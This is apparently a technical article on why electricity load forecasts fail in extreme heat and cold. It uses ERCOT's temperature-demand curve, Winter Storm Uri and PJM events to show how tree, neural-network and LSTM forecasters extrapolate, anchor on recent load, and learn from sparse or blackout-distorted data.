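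Sunshine warms buildings, which raises cooling demand, but it also powers rooftop solar panels, which reduces what their owners take from the grid. During the solar eclipse of August 2017, rooftop solar output in PJM's territory fell by about 1,700 MW, which should have raised the load on the grid, but the load fell by about 5,000 MW. PJM attributed this at least partly to a temperature drop of about 3 °F, but could not work out how much people's behaviour had contributed. Ordinary clouds also make people turn on lights, and can fill in the usual afternoon dip in load.

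Temperature can vary widely across the area a grid covers. Boston and Bedford, Massachusetts, are 15 miles apart but can differ by as much as 30 °F, according to ISO-NE (2023), which was adding Bedford to its weather stations. ISO-NE's weather data already covered temperature, dew point (a measure of moisture), wind speed and cloud cover, and ISO-NE was adding precipitation, wind direction, solar irradiance and another measure of humidity.

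Wind speed and precipitation seem to matter more in extremes. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) trained neural networks on Texas data and used SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to each prediction. During extreme events, the average contribution of air temperature was 1.8 times its normal size, compared with 3.2 times for wind speed and 2.7 times for precipitation. SHAP describes how a model uses its inputs, not why customers use electricity. The networks may partly have treated strong wind as a sign of a passing cold front.

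### Heat that builds up over several days

Buildings take time to warm up and cool down. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) compared load with the weather at delays of 0 to 12 hours and found the strongest correlation at three hours for temperature and humidity and at one hour for sunshine, which heats rooms quickly through windows. The walls and roofs of commercial buildings typically take two to four hours to respond, which fits the three-hour delay. Daily routine may account for some of that delay, though, since people come home and start cooking a few hours after the hottest part of the day.

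During a long heat wave, heat builds up in buildings from one day to the next. On the first day, walls, floors and furniture are still fairly cool and absorb some of the heat. If the night is cool, they release it. Under a heat dome the nights often stay warm, so the building starts the next morning warmer than the day before. According to PJM, air conditioners turn on earlier and stay on later after two or three hot days.

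The fifth day of a heat dome can bring more load than the first, even at the same temperature and humidity. *New York State Climate Impacts Assessment Chapter 06* (2024) describes this effect in New York City and Westchester County. Air conditioners also release hot air outdoors. A study of Arizona cited in the assessment found that this heat raised urban night-time temperatures by more than 1 °C, which leaves buildings less chance to cool.

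An air conditioner that already ran without a pause on the first afternoon of a heat wave can't use much more power on the fifth, but it can start at nine in the morning instead of noon and keep running past midnight. Because of this saturation, the afternoon peak may grow only a little while demand rises more in the hours before and after it.

Con Edison, the utility for New York City, accounts for the build-up with a weighted average of temperature and humidity over several days. NYISO uses a similar cumulative index. Suppose the weights are 70% for today, 20% for yesterday and 10% for the day before. If the daily temperature-humidity index jumps from 75 to 85 and stays there, the weighted value is 82 on the first hot day, 84 on the second and 85 on the third. The model's input therefore differs between the first day and the third, although the weather is the same on both.

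On the fifth day the three-day average is still 85, the same as on the third. If buildings or people take longer than three days to adjust, the model will miss the remaining increase in demand. A longer average would capture it but respond more slowly when the weather changes.

Long cold spells have a similar effect, since a building that has cooled throughout needs more heating than one that was warm the day before. PJM's long-term model accounts for both cases by including the current and previous days' heating and cooling degree days, which measure how far the temperature is below or above a comfortable level.

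### A curve fitted to Texas

Researchers often reduce all this to a formula. Abubakkar and colleagues use one for the ERCOT grid, taken from earlier work by Debnath and others, that joins two parabolas at 18.5 °C. With T as the air temperature in °C and D as the load in MW, it is

D(T) = 47.2T² − 1560.6T + 51,230 for T below 18.5

D(T) = 52.4T² − 864.5T + 35,523.9 for T of 18.5 and above

At 10 °C, for example, the first line gives 4,720 − 15,606 + 51,230 = 40,344 MW, or 40.3 GW. Differentiating the formula gives the slope, which on the cold side is 94.4T − 1560.6, or −617 MW per degree at 10 °C. The slope is negative because load rises as the temperature falls. The table gives the slope's absolute value, which is the load added by one more degree of cold on the left branch or of heat on the right.

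| Temperature | Load from the formula (GW) | Added by one more degree (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 71.6 | 2.5 |
| 0 °C | 51.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 °C | 40.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 °C | 39.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 °C | 56.7 | 2.3 |
| 40 °C | 84.8 | 3.3 |

A temperature drop from 10 °C to 0 °C adds about 11 GW of load, and a drop of another ten degrees adds about 20 GW. The table also shows why the same error in the weather forecast causes a larger error in the load forecast in extreme weather. If the temperature is 2 °C lower than predicted, the load is about 1.3 GW higher than expected near 10 °C but more than 5 GW higher near −10 °C.

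One weakness of the formula is that its two parabolas don't quite meet. At 18.5 °C, where they should join, the predicted load drops from 38.5 GW on the cold branch to 37.5 GW on the hot branch. This gap matters little to an operator because load is low at that temperature.

More seriously, an upward-opening parabola keeps getting steeper toward both extremes, so the formula can't represent saturation. In the Texas data, which run from 2018 to 2025, the highest temperature, averaged over three weather stations, is 43.1 °C. The formula gives 95.6 GW at that temperature, but the highest load in the data is 85.4 GW. Air conditioners running at their limit could explain part of the 10 GW gap, as could the year or hour in which the temperature occurred.

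The formula has no input for time of day or year, so it gives the same load for 0 °C at three in the morning as at breakfast time, and the same load in 2018 as in 2025. Demand on the grid grew by about 1.7% a year over that period, or around an eighth in total. Abubakkar and colleagues surround the curve with a band of two standard deviations to allow for such differences. They use the band to discourage implausible predictions during training, and the networks learn the rest from other inputs.

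A single curve is still useful for seeing how much temperature affects demand. But it describes the average behaviour of one grid over a few years, and the equipment that shapes it keeps changing.

### How the curve changes over the years

Texas provides the clearest evidence that demand can become more sensitive to cold. In *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*, Shaffer, Quintero and Rhodes (2022) used hourly data from 2002 to 2020 for each of ERCOT's eight weather zones. They grouped temperatures into 3 °C bands and estimated how much load in each band differed from load at 18.5 °C. They controlled for hour, weekday, month and year so that ordinary growth in demand would not look like a stronger response to cold.

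Between 2002–2006 and 2017–2020, load became more sensitive to cold in five of ERCOT's eight zones. Those five account for about 90% of ERCOT's demand. One zone changed little. In the two western zones, the curve of load against temperature became flatter, which is consistent with the growth there of electrified oil and gas production, whose demand depends less on temperature.

Shaffer and colleagues applied both curves to the temperatures of February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri hit Texas. The newer curve gave about 8% more load on average over the blackout period, and 10,800 MW more at the peak on the morning of 16 February. That difference is nearly as large as the error in ERCOT's seasonal forecast, which was 57,699 MW, about 12 GW below the record winter load of 69,692 MW reached on 14 February, before the power cuts. A curve from the early 2000s would have been badly wrong, though this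 doesn't show that ERCOT's planners used an outdated one. ERCOT's extreme scenario for that winter assumed a repeat of the cold weather of 2011, and such a scenario works only if planners combine the old weather with demand's current sensitivity to temperature.

The estimate of 10,800 MW depends on extrapolation, because Uri was colder than the weather in the data. Shaffer and colleagues extended both curves as straight lines in the logarithm of load. If the true curves bend at very low temperatures, the error largely cancels as long as both bend in the same way, but not if the newer one bends more, for instance because more homes now have backup heaters.

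Electric heating is the likely reason for the change. The share of Texas households that use it rose from 52% to 61% over about 15 years, an increase of roughly two million homes. Shaffer and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and lacked the household data to prove the cause. But the explanation fits what is known about heaters, and a simulation study they cite also found that more electric heating in Texas homes raises winter peaks. NationofChange's *Two years after its historic deep freeze Texas is increasingly vulnerable* (2023) reports that the state's winter peaks have been growing faster than its summer peaks and are more erratic.

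The type of electric heater matters as much as the number of heaters. Under one set of assumptions for New York in 2050, Maniaci gives a peak demand of about 10 kW for a home with resistance heating and 4.4 kW for one with a full-size air-source heat pump. Replacing resistance heating with a heat pump usually makes demand rise less steeply as the temperature falls, though the benefit shrinks in extreme cold, when the heat pump loses efficiency and its own backup may come on. Demand rises more steeply if the heat pump replaces a gas furnace. Under the same assumptions, electric heating would add about 20,400 MW in total, not far below New York's highest winter peak between 2000 and 2019.

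Planners across North America expect winter demand to grow faster than summer demand. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* (2026) reports that NERC projects growth of 245 GW in the winter peak and 224 GW in the summer peak over the ten years to 2035. Only part of that growth steepens the curve of demand against temperature. Data centres, for example, raise load in all weather, which moves the whole curve up with little change in its slope.

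In New England's projections, heating accounts for more of the change. In 2025, ISO-NE expected the winter peak to roughly double to 40,278 MW by 2045, mainly because of electric heating and vehicles, while the summer peak would rise by about 30%. Winter peaks would overtake summer ones by the mid-2030s. For its 2026 forecast, ISO-NE proposed new assumptions about how well homes with heat pumps are insulated and how much resistance backup they use, which slow the projected growth in winter demand and delay the switch to a winter peak. The direction of the trend is clear, but its speed depends on equipment details that planners are still working out.

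How demand responds to heat can also change, especially in places where air conditioning used to be rare. Seattle's electricity demand has traditionally peaked in winter. During the 2021 heat dome, it reached a summer record of 1,533 MW, about 500 MW more than is usual in summer, according to the local utility, Seattle City Light (2024). The utility expects summer demand to keep rising as more residents install air conditioners and heat pumps, which can also cool.

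Some of this change may happen within a single summer, because portable air conditioners need no installation and people can buy them during a heat wave. *The impact of heatwave-driven air conditioning adoption on electricity demand* (2025) simulated such purchases in Germany and found that they could add up to 12.9 GW of load at seven in the evening, when solar output is falling. The result depends heavily on the temperature at which people are assumed to switch the machines on, for which there are few German data. If the estimate is even roughly right, a curve fitted to earlier German summers would greatly underestimate how much demand rises with temperature.

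## Why do models go wrong at temperatures they have not seen?

A learned forecaster predicts a load for any temperature, even one colder or hotter than any in its training data. Within the range of that data, fitting the model to past loads keeps its forecasts close to the actual load. Beyond that range, the forecast depends mostly on the model's mathematical form. Two models that agree to within 1% on ordinary days can therefore differ by many gigawatts at record temperatures.

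Extrapolation is prediction outside the range of the data. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, note that a method can offer guarantees outside that range only if it adds assumptions about how the relation between inputs and output continues. No method is best for all data, because each assumption suits only some relations. Most load forecasters contain such an assumption, whether or not their engineers chose it.

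### What each kind of model does beyond its data

Tree ensembles predict the same load for all temperatures beyond their last split on temperature. Suppose the coldest night in the training data was −5 °C and a tree's last split is at −3 °C. Every colder hour ends in the same branch and gets the same prediction, normally the average load of the training hours in that branch. A random forest averages many such trees. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that the forest's prediction is therefore a weighted average of loads in the training data and can't exceed the highest of them. The paper's example is a forecast of corn yields in years hotter and drier than any in the data. Gradient boosting adds up corrections instead of averaging, so its prediction can go somewhat above the training maximum. But each tree's output is constant beyond its last split, so a further drop in temperature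 doesn't change the prediction.

This limit applies to whatever the trees predict, which doesn't have to be load. In *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), the trees output the parameters of a simple time-series model, such as a multiplier for recent load. The multiplier stays constant beyond the range of the training data, but the forecast can still exceed every load in that data if recent load is high.

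Similar-day matching has much the same limit as a tree. On a record-cold night, its forecast is the load from the coldest day in the archive. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, built a related neural-network method for extreme weather. One network scores each past case by its similarity to the conditions ahead and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Another turns the weighted combination of cases into a forecast, which doesn't have to lie within the range of past loads. But because the weights always add up to 1, the model gives past cases the same total weight even when none of them resembles the coming night.

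Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of such a network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the training data in any fixed direction.

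The idea of the proof is easiest to see with temperature as the only input. A unit is on when w × T + b is positive, where T is the temperature on the network's internal scale, w is a weight and b is a constant. As T moves further from zero, b becomes small compared with w × T, until the sign of w alone decides whether the unit is on. Once this is true of every unit, none of them switches again, and the network's output is a sum of straight lines, which is itself a straight line. At distance t from zero, the share of units that have yet to switch is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the slope approaches its final value at roughly that rate.

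The theorem covers very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps. In experiments, Xu and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks of various depths and widths, often starting close to the edge of the training data. Beyond the data, a straight line always explained more than 99% of the variation in the network's output. The networks could not extrapolate a quadratic function, which is a problem for load forecasting because the usual formula for the temperature-demand curve is quadratic. Under the theorem, the line need not continue the slope at the edge of the data, because its slope depends on the whole training set.

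An LSTM's forecasts level off as its inputs become more extreme. Each memory unit's output stays between −1 and 1 because it is the product of a gate, which lies between 0 and 1, and a hyperbolic tangent, which lies between −1 and 1. The forecast is usually a constant plus a weighted sum of these outputs, so it can't exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for LSTMs that predict river flow in 196 Swiss catchments. It was 73 mm a day, although the training data contained a flood of 183 mm a day.

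Baste and colleagues then replaced heavy rain in the inputs with rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 50, 100 or 300 years. Each further increase in rain raised predicted flow by less, even before most of the memory units had reached their limits, because the gates kept much of the added rain out of the memory. Larger networks and more varied training data reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it.

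Load varies much less than river flow. In the Texas data that Abubakkar and colleagues used, the highest load is about three times the lowest, while a flood can be many times the usual flow. An LSTM for load should therefore reach the highest values in its training data more easily than one for river flow, but its output will still level off somewhere above them. Transformers are harder to classify because most of them rescale their internal values at every layer. The ReLU theorem therefore doesn't apply to them directly, and their output may level off too.

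### A night at −12 °C in Texas

The formula for the Texas temperature-demand curve lets us compare these rules. Suppose the formula is exactly right and a model's training data include nothing colder than −5 °C, where load is 60.2 GW. If the temperature then falls to −12 °C one night, load rises to 76.8 GW.

| Rule beyond −5 °C | Forecast at −12 °C (GW) | Error (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, as in a tree ensemble | 60.2 | −16.5 |
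| Straight line through the points at 5 °C and −5 °C | 71.1 | −5.6 |
| Straight line with the curve's slope at −5 °C | 74.4 | −2.3 |
| The same parabola | 76.8 | 0 |

The constant forecast is about 22% too low. The line through the two points is about 7% too low because it uses the average slope over ten degrees, and the curve is steeper at the cold end. That 7% error is close to PJM's day-ahead errors in Winter Storm Elliott, although those had several causes. A ReLU network could follow either line, or one with another slope. In a real model, wind, recent load and other inputs would change these results. A tree ensemble might also be closer if its training data included high summer loads and its trees could connect those loads with a cold night.

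The parabola has no error because the example assumes that demand follows one. Regressions often include higher powers of temperature, and these can cause errors that grow quickly at unseen temperatures. For example, adding the term (T + 5)(T − 5)(T − 15), in MW, to the Texas formula changes the load by less than 400 MW, or 1% at most, between −5 and 15 °C, so noisy data could hardly rule it out. At −12 °C, the term lowers the forecast by 3.2 GW, or raises it by the same amount if its sign is reversed.

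### When demand levels off

In this example, steeper extrapolations have smaller errors, but the order reverses if demand saturates. Suppose the training data stop at 35 °C, where the Texas formula gives 69.5 GW, and each further degree adds only 1 GW because most air conditioners are already at full power. Load at 40 °C is then 74.5 GW. The constant forecast is 5.0 GW too low, a line with the curve's slope at 35 °C is 9.0 GW too high, and the parabola is 10.3 GW too high. If load did not rise at all above 35 °C, the constant forecast would be exactly right.

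Data that stop at 35 °C can't show which of these cases will apply at 40 °C. Knowledge of the equipment gives only a rough answer. Experts in the Chinese power industry consulted for *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) put the start of saturation at about 41 °C. This rule of thumb is about 10 °C above the point at which the slope of NYISO's curve starts to fall.

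Yang and colleagues also tested how well several models extrapolate, using data from Henan province, China. They trained the models on the warm months from 2020 to June 2022, then tested them on July 2022, when the province's surface temperature rose above 40 °C on the 14th. Three of the models were additive, which means they add up a separate curve for each input. They built these curves from trees, flat steps or smooth functions, and their temperature curves stopped rising above 39 °C. Yang and colleagues' own additive model builds its curves from connected straight lines, and its temperature curve kept rising.

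The effect on accuracy was small. The root-mean-square percentage error on 14 July was 7.2% for the straight-line model, 7.4% for the tree-based model, 8.1% for the smooth curves and 9.4% for the flat steps. The errors differed noticeably only between noon and 4 p.m., the hottest hours. A regression on powers of temperature had the largest error that day, at 10.0%, but its error over the whole test period was 36%, so something other than extrapolation must have been wrong with it. The test shows that flat extrapolation happens in real load models, but one day only slightly hotter than the training data can't show how much it would increase errors in a more extreme event.

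### Leaning on recent load

Most forecasters also use recent load, which can pull a forecast back towards yesterday's conditions even when the temperature is familiar. This is called anchoring, and a simple model shows how it works:

forecast = w × yesterday's load + (1 − w) × load estimated from the weather

The weight w is between 0 and 1. If the weather-based estimate is correct, the error is w × (yesterday's load − today's load). In the table, w is 0.2. Monday is mild, and a cold front raises load at a given hour from 45 to 65 GW for two days.

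| Day | Actual load (GW) | Forecast (GW) | Error (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, cold arrives | 65 | 61 | −4 |
| Wednesday, cold continues | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Thursday, cold leaves | 45 | 49 | +4 |
| Friday, mild | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The forecast is too low when the cold arrives and too high when it leaves.

A day-ahead forecast can lag for longer. When an operator prepares Tuesday evening's forecast on Monday morning, the latest evening load on record is Sunday's. If the formula uses the load from two days earlier, the forecast is 4 GW too low on Tuesday and Wednesday, and 4 GW too high on Thursday and Friday.

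Training can favour a large weight because yesterday's load is a good predictor on ordinary days. Let s be the typical error of the weather-based estimate and d the typical change in load from one day to the next. If the two are unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest mean squared error is

w = s² / (s² + d²)

With s at 1 GW and d at 2 GW, the best weight is 0.2. For a front that changes load by 20 GW, it would be about 0.002. One fixed weight can't suit both situations. An LSTM or a Transformer can in principle rely less on recent load when the temperature changes sharply, but it has to learn this from past fronts.

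Leaving out recent load would discard information that temperature alone lacks, such as heat stored in buildings or the effect of closed schools. Recent load also corrects part of an extrapolation error. If the weather-based estimate is 5.6 GW too low throughout a cold spell, the combined forecast is only 4.5 GW too low on the second night, because the previous day's load already includes the extra heating.

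Abubakkar and colleagues built a Transformer that predicts the next hour's load from the previous 24 hours, without using forecast weather. They report that averaging its output with another network's helped most when cold fronts arrived, and they attribute this to the Transformer's "tendency to anchor on the previous 24-hour trajectory". However, they don't give a separate error for the hours when cold fronts arrived.

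In one of their examples, the error went the other way. Early in a cold snap on 22 December 2024, a version of their model without physical constraints briefly forecast about 3,100 MW too much load, whereas anchoring on yesterday's level would have made the forecast too low. This may be because the network extrapolated a recent rise. If load has just risen by 3 GW in an hour and the model adds another 3 GW, it will overshoot when the real rise slows to 1 GW. Recent load can therefore cause errors in either direction at the start of a front, depending on whether the model relies more on the load's level or its trend.

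People can anchor too, as PJM's team did when it lowered its forecast for 24 December during Elliott.

### Scaling the input to the recent window

Many deep forecasters have a form of anchoring built into their design. Before the network processes a window of past load, a preliminary step subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. A final step reverses this:

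scaled load = (load − window mean) / window standard deviation

forecast = window mean + window standard deviation × network output

Researchers call this reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN. *NoRIN* (2026) says that nearly all modern forecasting networks use it, including the Transformers PatchTST and iTransformer. The original version also has two trainable parameters. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) found that these brought no benefit.

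Scaling load by the mean and standard deviation of the past week can help a network forecast loads above its training range. Suppose the network's output never exceeds 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. After an ordinary week with a mean of 45 GW and a standard deviation of 4 GW, the highest possible forecast is 55 GW. After a cold week with a mean of 62 GW and the same standard deviation, it is 72 GW. Because this limit rises with recent load, the network can handle a long cold spell even if its training data included only mild winters.

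However, the scaling works best in the middle of a long event and worst at the start and end. On the first cold morning, the window still contains ordinary hours, so a load of 65 GW is five standard deviations above the mean. The forecast can't exceed 55 GW, which is 10 GW too low. When the cold ends, the window is still full of high loads. If the output can't go below −2.5 either, the forecast can't fall below 52 GW, which is 7 GW too high for a load of 45 GW.

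Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST networks on several collections of time series to compare RevIN with ordinary scaling, which uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set. When the networks forecast 24 hours of electricity use from a week of data, RevIN reduced the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93. For road traffic, it raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30.

The electricity result probably overstates how much RevIN would help a grid operator. The tests used customers who were absent from the training data, and customers differ greatly in how much electricity they use. RevIN removes those differences in scale. They don't arise when a model is trained and used on a single grid's total load, though growth in demand and changes in the weather can still cause errors. The traffic series already had similar levels in training and testing, and scaling each window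 made the two sets of data less alike.

Scaling can also remove information that the network needs. Berthelier and colleagues give an example with saturation. In one heat wave, load may rise from 50 to 60 GW while many air conditioners are still off. In another, it may rise from 70 to 80 GW when nearly all of them are running. The two windows look identical after scaling, so a network that receives only the scaled windows predicts the same further rise, relative to the spread, even though the two cases need different forecasts.

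The loss is more serious if engineers scale temperature in the same way. A fall from 25 to 15 °C and a fall from 10 to 0 °C can look the same after scaling. By the Texas formula, the first lowers load by about 8 GW because people need less cooling, while the second raises it by about 11 GW because they need more heating. The network can distinguish the two only if it receives the actual temperature or some other input that reveals it. Some newer designs feed the window's mean and standard deviation back into the network, but Berthelier and colleagues know of no simple method that works for every type of model.

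### Familiar inputs in unfamiliar combinations

A model can have to extrapolate even when every input lies within its usual range. Suppose the training data include many cold workdays and several mild holidays, but no cold holiday. Load at a given hour is 45 GW on a mild workday, 40 GW on a mild holiday and 65 GW on a cold workday. All the models below fit those three cases exactly, but they disagree about a cold holiday:

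- An additive model subtracts 5 GW for the holiday and predicts 60 GW.
- A model that treats the holiday as a percentage reduction predicts about 58 GW.
- A tree that splits first on temperature, and separates holidays only among mild days, predicts 65 GW.
- A tree that splits first on holidays, and separates temperatures only among workdays, predicts 40 GW.

Nothing in the data favors any one of these. The additive forecast assumes that a holiday lowers demand as much in deep cold as in mild weather, but the reduction could be smaller in deep cold if more people are at home with the heating on. PJM faced this combination of a holiday and deep cold during Winter Storm Elliott.

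A neural network may be wrong outside its training data even if the true relation is simple. Xu and colleagues showed that ReLU networks can learn to extrapolate a linear relation if the training data extend in every direction from the origin, including directions in which several inputs vary together. When they restricted the data to some directions, the errors outside the data became much larger, even though the relation was still linear. They compare such restricted data to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

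Summer heat in October causes a similar problem. A temperature of 92 °F (33 °C) is common in July, and any model's data include many October days. But if a regression fits a separate temperature curve for each month, its October curve may rest on data that stop at 75 or 80 °F, so forecasting demand at 92 °F requires ordinary extrapolation. Using one curve for the whole year assumes that people cool their homes and offices in October as they do in July. They may not, since schools are open, the days are shorter and some people may have put away their window units.

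In early October 2019, temperatures in PJM's territory rose into the 90s °F, by PJM's account. PJM's *A Review of the October 2019 Performance Assessment Event* (2019) says that the heat led to emergency procedures and to the first request in more than five years for customers to cut their demand under contract. The load forecast was well off, and in mid-November PJM staff still could not fully explain why, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2019). Heat at an unfamiliar time of year is a plausible cause, but PJM's difficulty explaining the error is a reason not to treat it as established.

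These cases are hard to detect in advance. An operator who checks each input against its past minimum and maximum gets no warning of a cold holiday or a hot October day. Checking combinations of inputs is difficult because even ten temperature bands, 24 hours, 12 months and a holiday marker make 5,760 of them. Three years of data contain only 26,280 hours, most of them in ordinary weather, so many combinations never occur. With the 2,016 input numbers in Debnath and Mia's model, it is unclear where the range of the data ends. A practical check would have to measure how far a new day lies from similar past days, and engineers would have to decide which differences matter for load.

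## Why do the data teach so little about extremes?

Extrapolation would be a smaller problem if the training data contained more extreme weather. Most load archives include only a few days of severe cold over several years. The load recorded on those days may differ from the amount of electricity customers wanted to use, and data from old cold spells reflect homes and businesses that have since changed.

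### Three days in five years

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, which is usually the average squared error over all the training hours. Abubakkar and colleagues trained on the years 2018 to 2022, or 43,824 hours. A three-day extreme fills 72 of those hours, or 0.16%. Suppose the model's error is 1 GW in an ordinary hour and 5 GW in an extreme one. The squares are 1 and 25, so the extreme hours' share of the loss is

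(72 × 25) / (72 × 25 + 43,752 × 1) = 1,800 / 45,552 ≈ 4%

Halving the model's error in the extreme hours would lower the loss by about 3%, and so would cutting its error in ordinary hours by about 1.5%. The first change might prevent a power shortage, while an operator would hardly notice the second. If the loss uses absolute errors instead of squared ones, the extreme hours account for only 0.8% of it.

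Abubakkar and colleagues updated their networks' parameters after every 64 samples, or 685 times in one pass through the data. If the samples are in random order, about 68 of those updates include any of the 72 extreme hours, and the other 90% include none.

The data teach little about extremes because they contain very few extreme hours. Ruan, Peng and colleagues write in *Hybrid Deep Learning for Practical Energy Demand Forecasting* that minimising the average loss "inherently downweights rare extremes", but each extreme hour has the same weight as any other. How rare these hours are depends on the definition. Ruan and colleagues put heat waves and cold snaps far below 1% of a five-year record, but they also count 18 heat waves and 12 cold snaps in 1,825 days, which is more than 1% even if each lasted a single day. Debnath and Mia use a looser rule, three or more days in the hottest or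 coldest 5% for the month, which covers 6.2 to 9.8% of their test hours. A model has plenty of data on the cold that comes every winter, but little on hours much colder than that.

A big network or a deep tree can fit extreme hours closely even when they make up a small share of the loss, because its prediction at −12 °C need not affect its prediction at 15 °C. The small share matters when something limits the fit. A regression has only a few terms, and engineers often stop training a network once its error on separate data no longer improves. Even a model that fits all 72 hours closely may have learned little more than the details of one storm.

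### Why 72 hours count as about one observation

The hours of one storm share the same wind and snow, the same holiday or school closure, and the same heaters. If demand is higher than expected in one hour, it is probably higher than expected in the next for the same reason.

Suppose load in each storm differs from a model's curve by an amount specific to that storm, typically 3 GW, and each hour adds a random difference of about 1 GW. An estimate of how far off the curve is, on average, in deep cold has a typical error of √(9 + 1), or 3.2 GW, if it uses a single hour from one storm. Using all 72 hours of that storm lowers the error only to √(9 + 1/72), or 3.0 GW. Using one hour from each of five storms would lower it to 1.4 GW.

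Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If n is the number of hours and r is the correlation between the differences in any two of them, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In this example r is 0.9, so the 72 hours are equivalent to about 1.1 independent observations. Debnath and Mia report an even higher correlation, 0.990, between PJM's load at a given hour and its load 24 hours earlier. But much of that comes from daily routine, which a model can already predict from the calendar. The r in the formula is the correlation that remains after the model accounts for such patterns, so it should be lower. Even if r were 0.5, the 72 hours would be equivalent to only about two independent observations.

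Hourly data from three cold mornings in one storm show when the peak comes and how steep it is, but they can't show how much the next storm will differ.

Researchers who study extreme weather often keep only one value per season from a long record. For *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?*, Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021) had more than 600,000 hourly temperatures, starting in 1950. To estimate how often severe cold occurs, they kept one maximum per winter for each length of cold spell, which left about 70 values per length.

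The same storm also can't be used for both training and testing. Abubakkar and colleagues trained their model on Winter Storm Uri, so they can't use Uri to test how it performs in a new storm. Debnath and Mia describe Uri as a stress test in their test data, but by their own dates the test period starts in January 2022. They used the first half of 2021, which includes Uri, to adjust the model's prediction intervals. Hu and colleagues point out that updating a model during a storm is also of limited help, because the new data are too few and arrive too late.

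### When the record shows supply instead of demand

Models learn to reproduce recorded load, which on an ordinary day matches what customers wanted to use. During load shedding, recorded load is only what the grid supplied, so it is a lower limit on demand. Hartley, Medlock and Hung write in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021* that "true electricity demand was not measured". The gap between recorded load and demand tends to be largest when customers need the most power.

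ERCOT ordered the first power cuts at about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) gives ERCOT's estimates of what load would have been without the cuts: 75,573 MW at 8 a.m. that day and 76,819 MW at 9 a.m. on the 16th. Power cuts and other reductions exceeded 32,000 MW that second morning, leaving a recorded load of roughly 45 GW. The formula for the Texas temperature-demand curve gives the same load at about 5 °C. The official winter record in ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview* (2021) was set the evening before the cuts began and is about 7 GW below the estimated peak.

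A model trained on the raw record can learn that deep cold lowers demand. Suppose a decision tree is trained on hours near −5 °C from several ordinary cold spells, with the formula's load of 60.2 GW. Its only hours below −10 °C come from Uri, when power cuts held load to 45 GW. The tree puts these colder hours in a separate branch and predicts 45 GW there. If the next storm reaches −12 °C without power cuts, load by the formula is 76.8 GW and the forecast is 32 GW too low. Without the Uri data, the tree would have repeated its value for −5 °C and been 16.5 GW too low, so in this example the distorted data make the forecast worse than no data would. A real branch would also include some cold hours from before the cuts, which would raise its average.

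Squaring the errors makes the problem worse. According to Shaffer and colleagues, the cuts left nearly 1,000 GWh of demand unserved, an average of 14 GW if spread over 72 hours. If a model predicted the true demand in those hours and had a typical error of 1 GW at other times, each hour of power cuts would add about 196 to its total squared error. The 72 hours together would make up about a quarter of its loss, compared with only 4% for three correctly recorded extreme days with errors of 5 GW. Training would therefore push the model fairly strongly towards the recorded load, which leaves out the unserved demand.

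Abubakkar and colleagues take their load data from ERCOT's hourly archive. Their training period includes Winter Storm Uri, but they describe no correction for the power cuts. Debnath and Mia remove any hour whose load is more than three standard deviations from the median of the surrounding week, intending to remove faulty readings and keep real extremes. But power cuts that last for days shift the median and widen the spread, so the rule may keep those hours. It is more likely to remove a real peak of two or three hours in an otherwise mild week.

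#### Leaving the hours out or filling them in

Some researchers leave out the affected period. Shaffer and colleagues excluded 2021, partly because of the load shedding. In *The Impact of Neglecting Climate Change and Variability on ERCOT's Forecasts*, Lee and Dessler (2022) compared their model with the highest load of each past winter but skipped 2021 for the same reason. Excluding 2021 avoids false labels but also removes the coldest event in the data.

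Some studies replace the recorded load with an estimate. *How Much Demand Flexibility Could Have Spared Texas from the 2021 Outage?* (2022) uses ERCOT's seven-day-ahead load forecast as the load that would have occurred without cuts. That may be good enough for studying blackouts, but a forecaster trained on such values would learn to copy ERCOT's model, including its mistakes in extreme cold. The training values would also depend on which forecast the engineers chose. For 8 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT's forecast from a week earlier was nearly 17 GW below its later estimate, while its forecast from the day before was 3.5 GW below.

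Estimates made after Uri also disagree. Lee and Dessler put peak demand at 82 GW, whereas ERCOT told them 76 GW. They could not explain the difference because ERCOT's method is not public. Their own method fits a curve relating daily load to temperature for each winter, then converts daily averages to peaks. It reproduces the peaks of earlier winters with a typical error of 1.5 GW, but the coldest day of 2021 was 3.4 °C colder than the coldest of 2011, the last very cold winter before it. The 82 GW estimate may therefore depend a good deal on how the curve extends into deep cold. Engineers want a correct label for Uri to help them build a model that works in extreme cold, but they already need such a model to produce the label.

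ERCOT's planning also looks worse under Lee and Dessler's estimate of peak demand than under ERCOT's own. Their estimate is about 15 GW above ERCOT's extreme scenario, while ERCOT's is only 9.6 GW above it.

#### Smaller distortions

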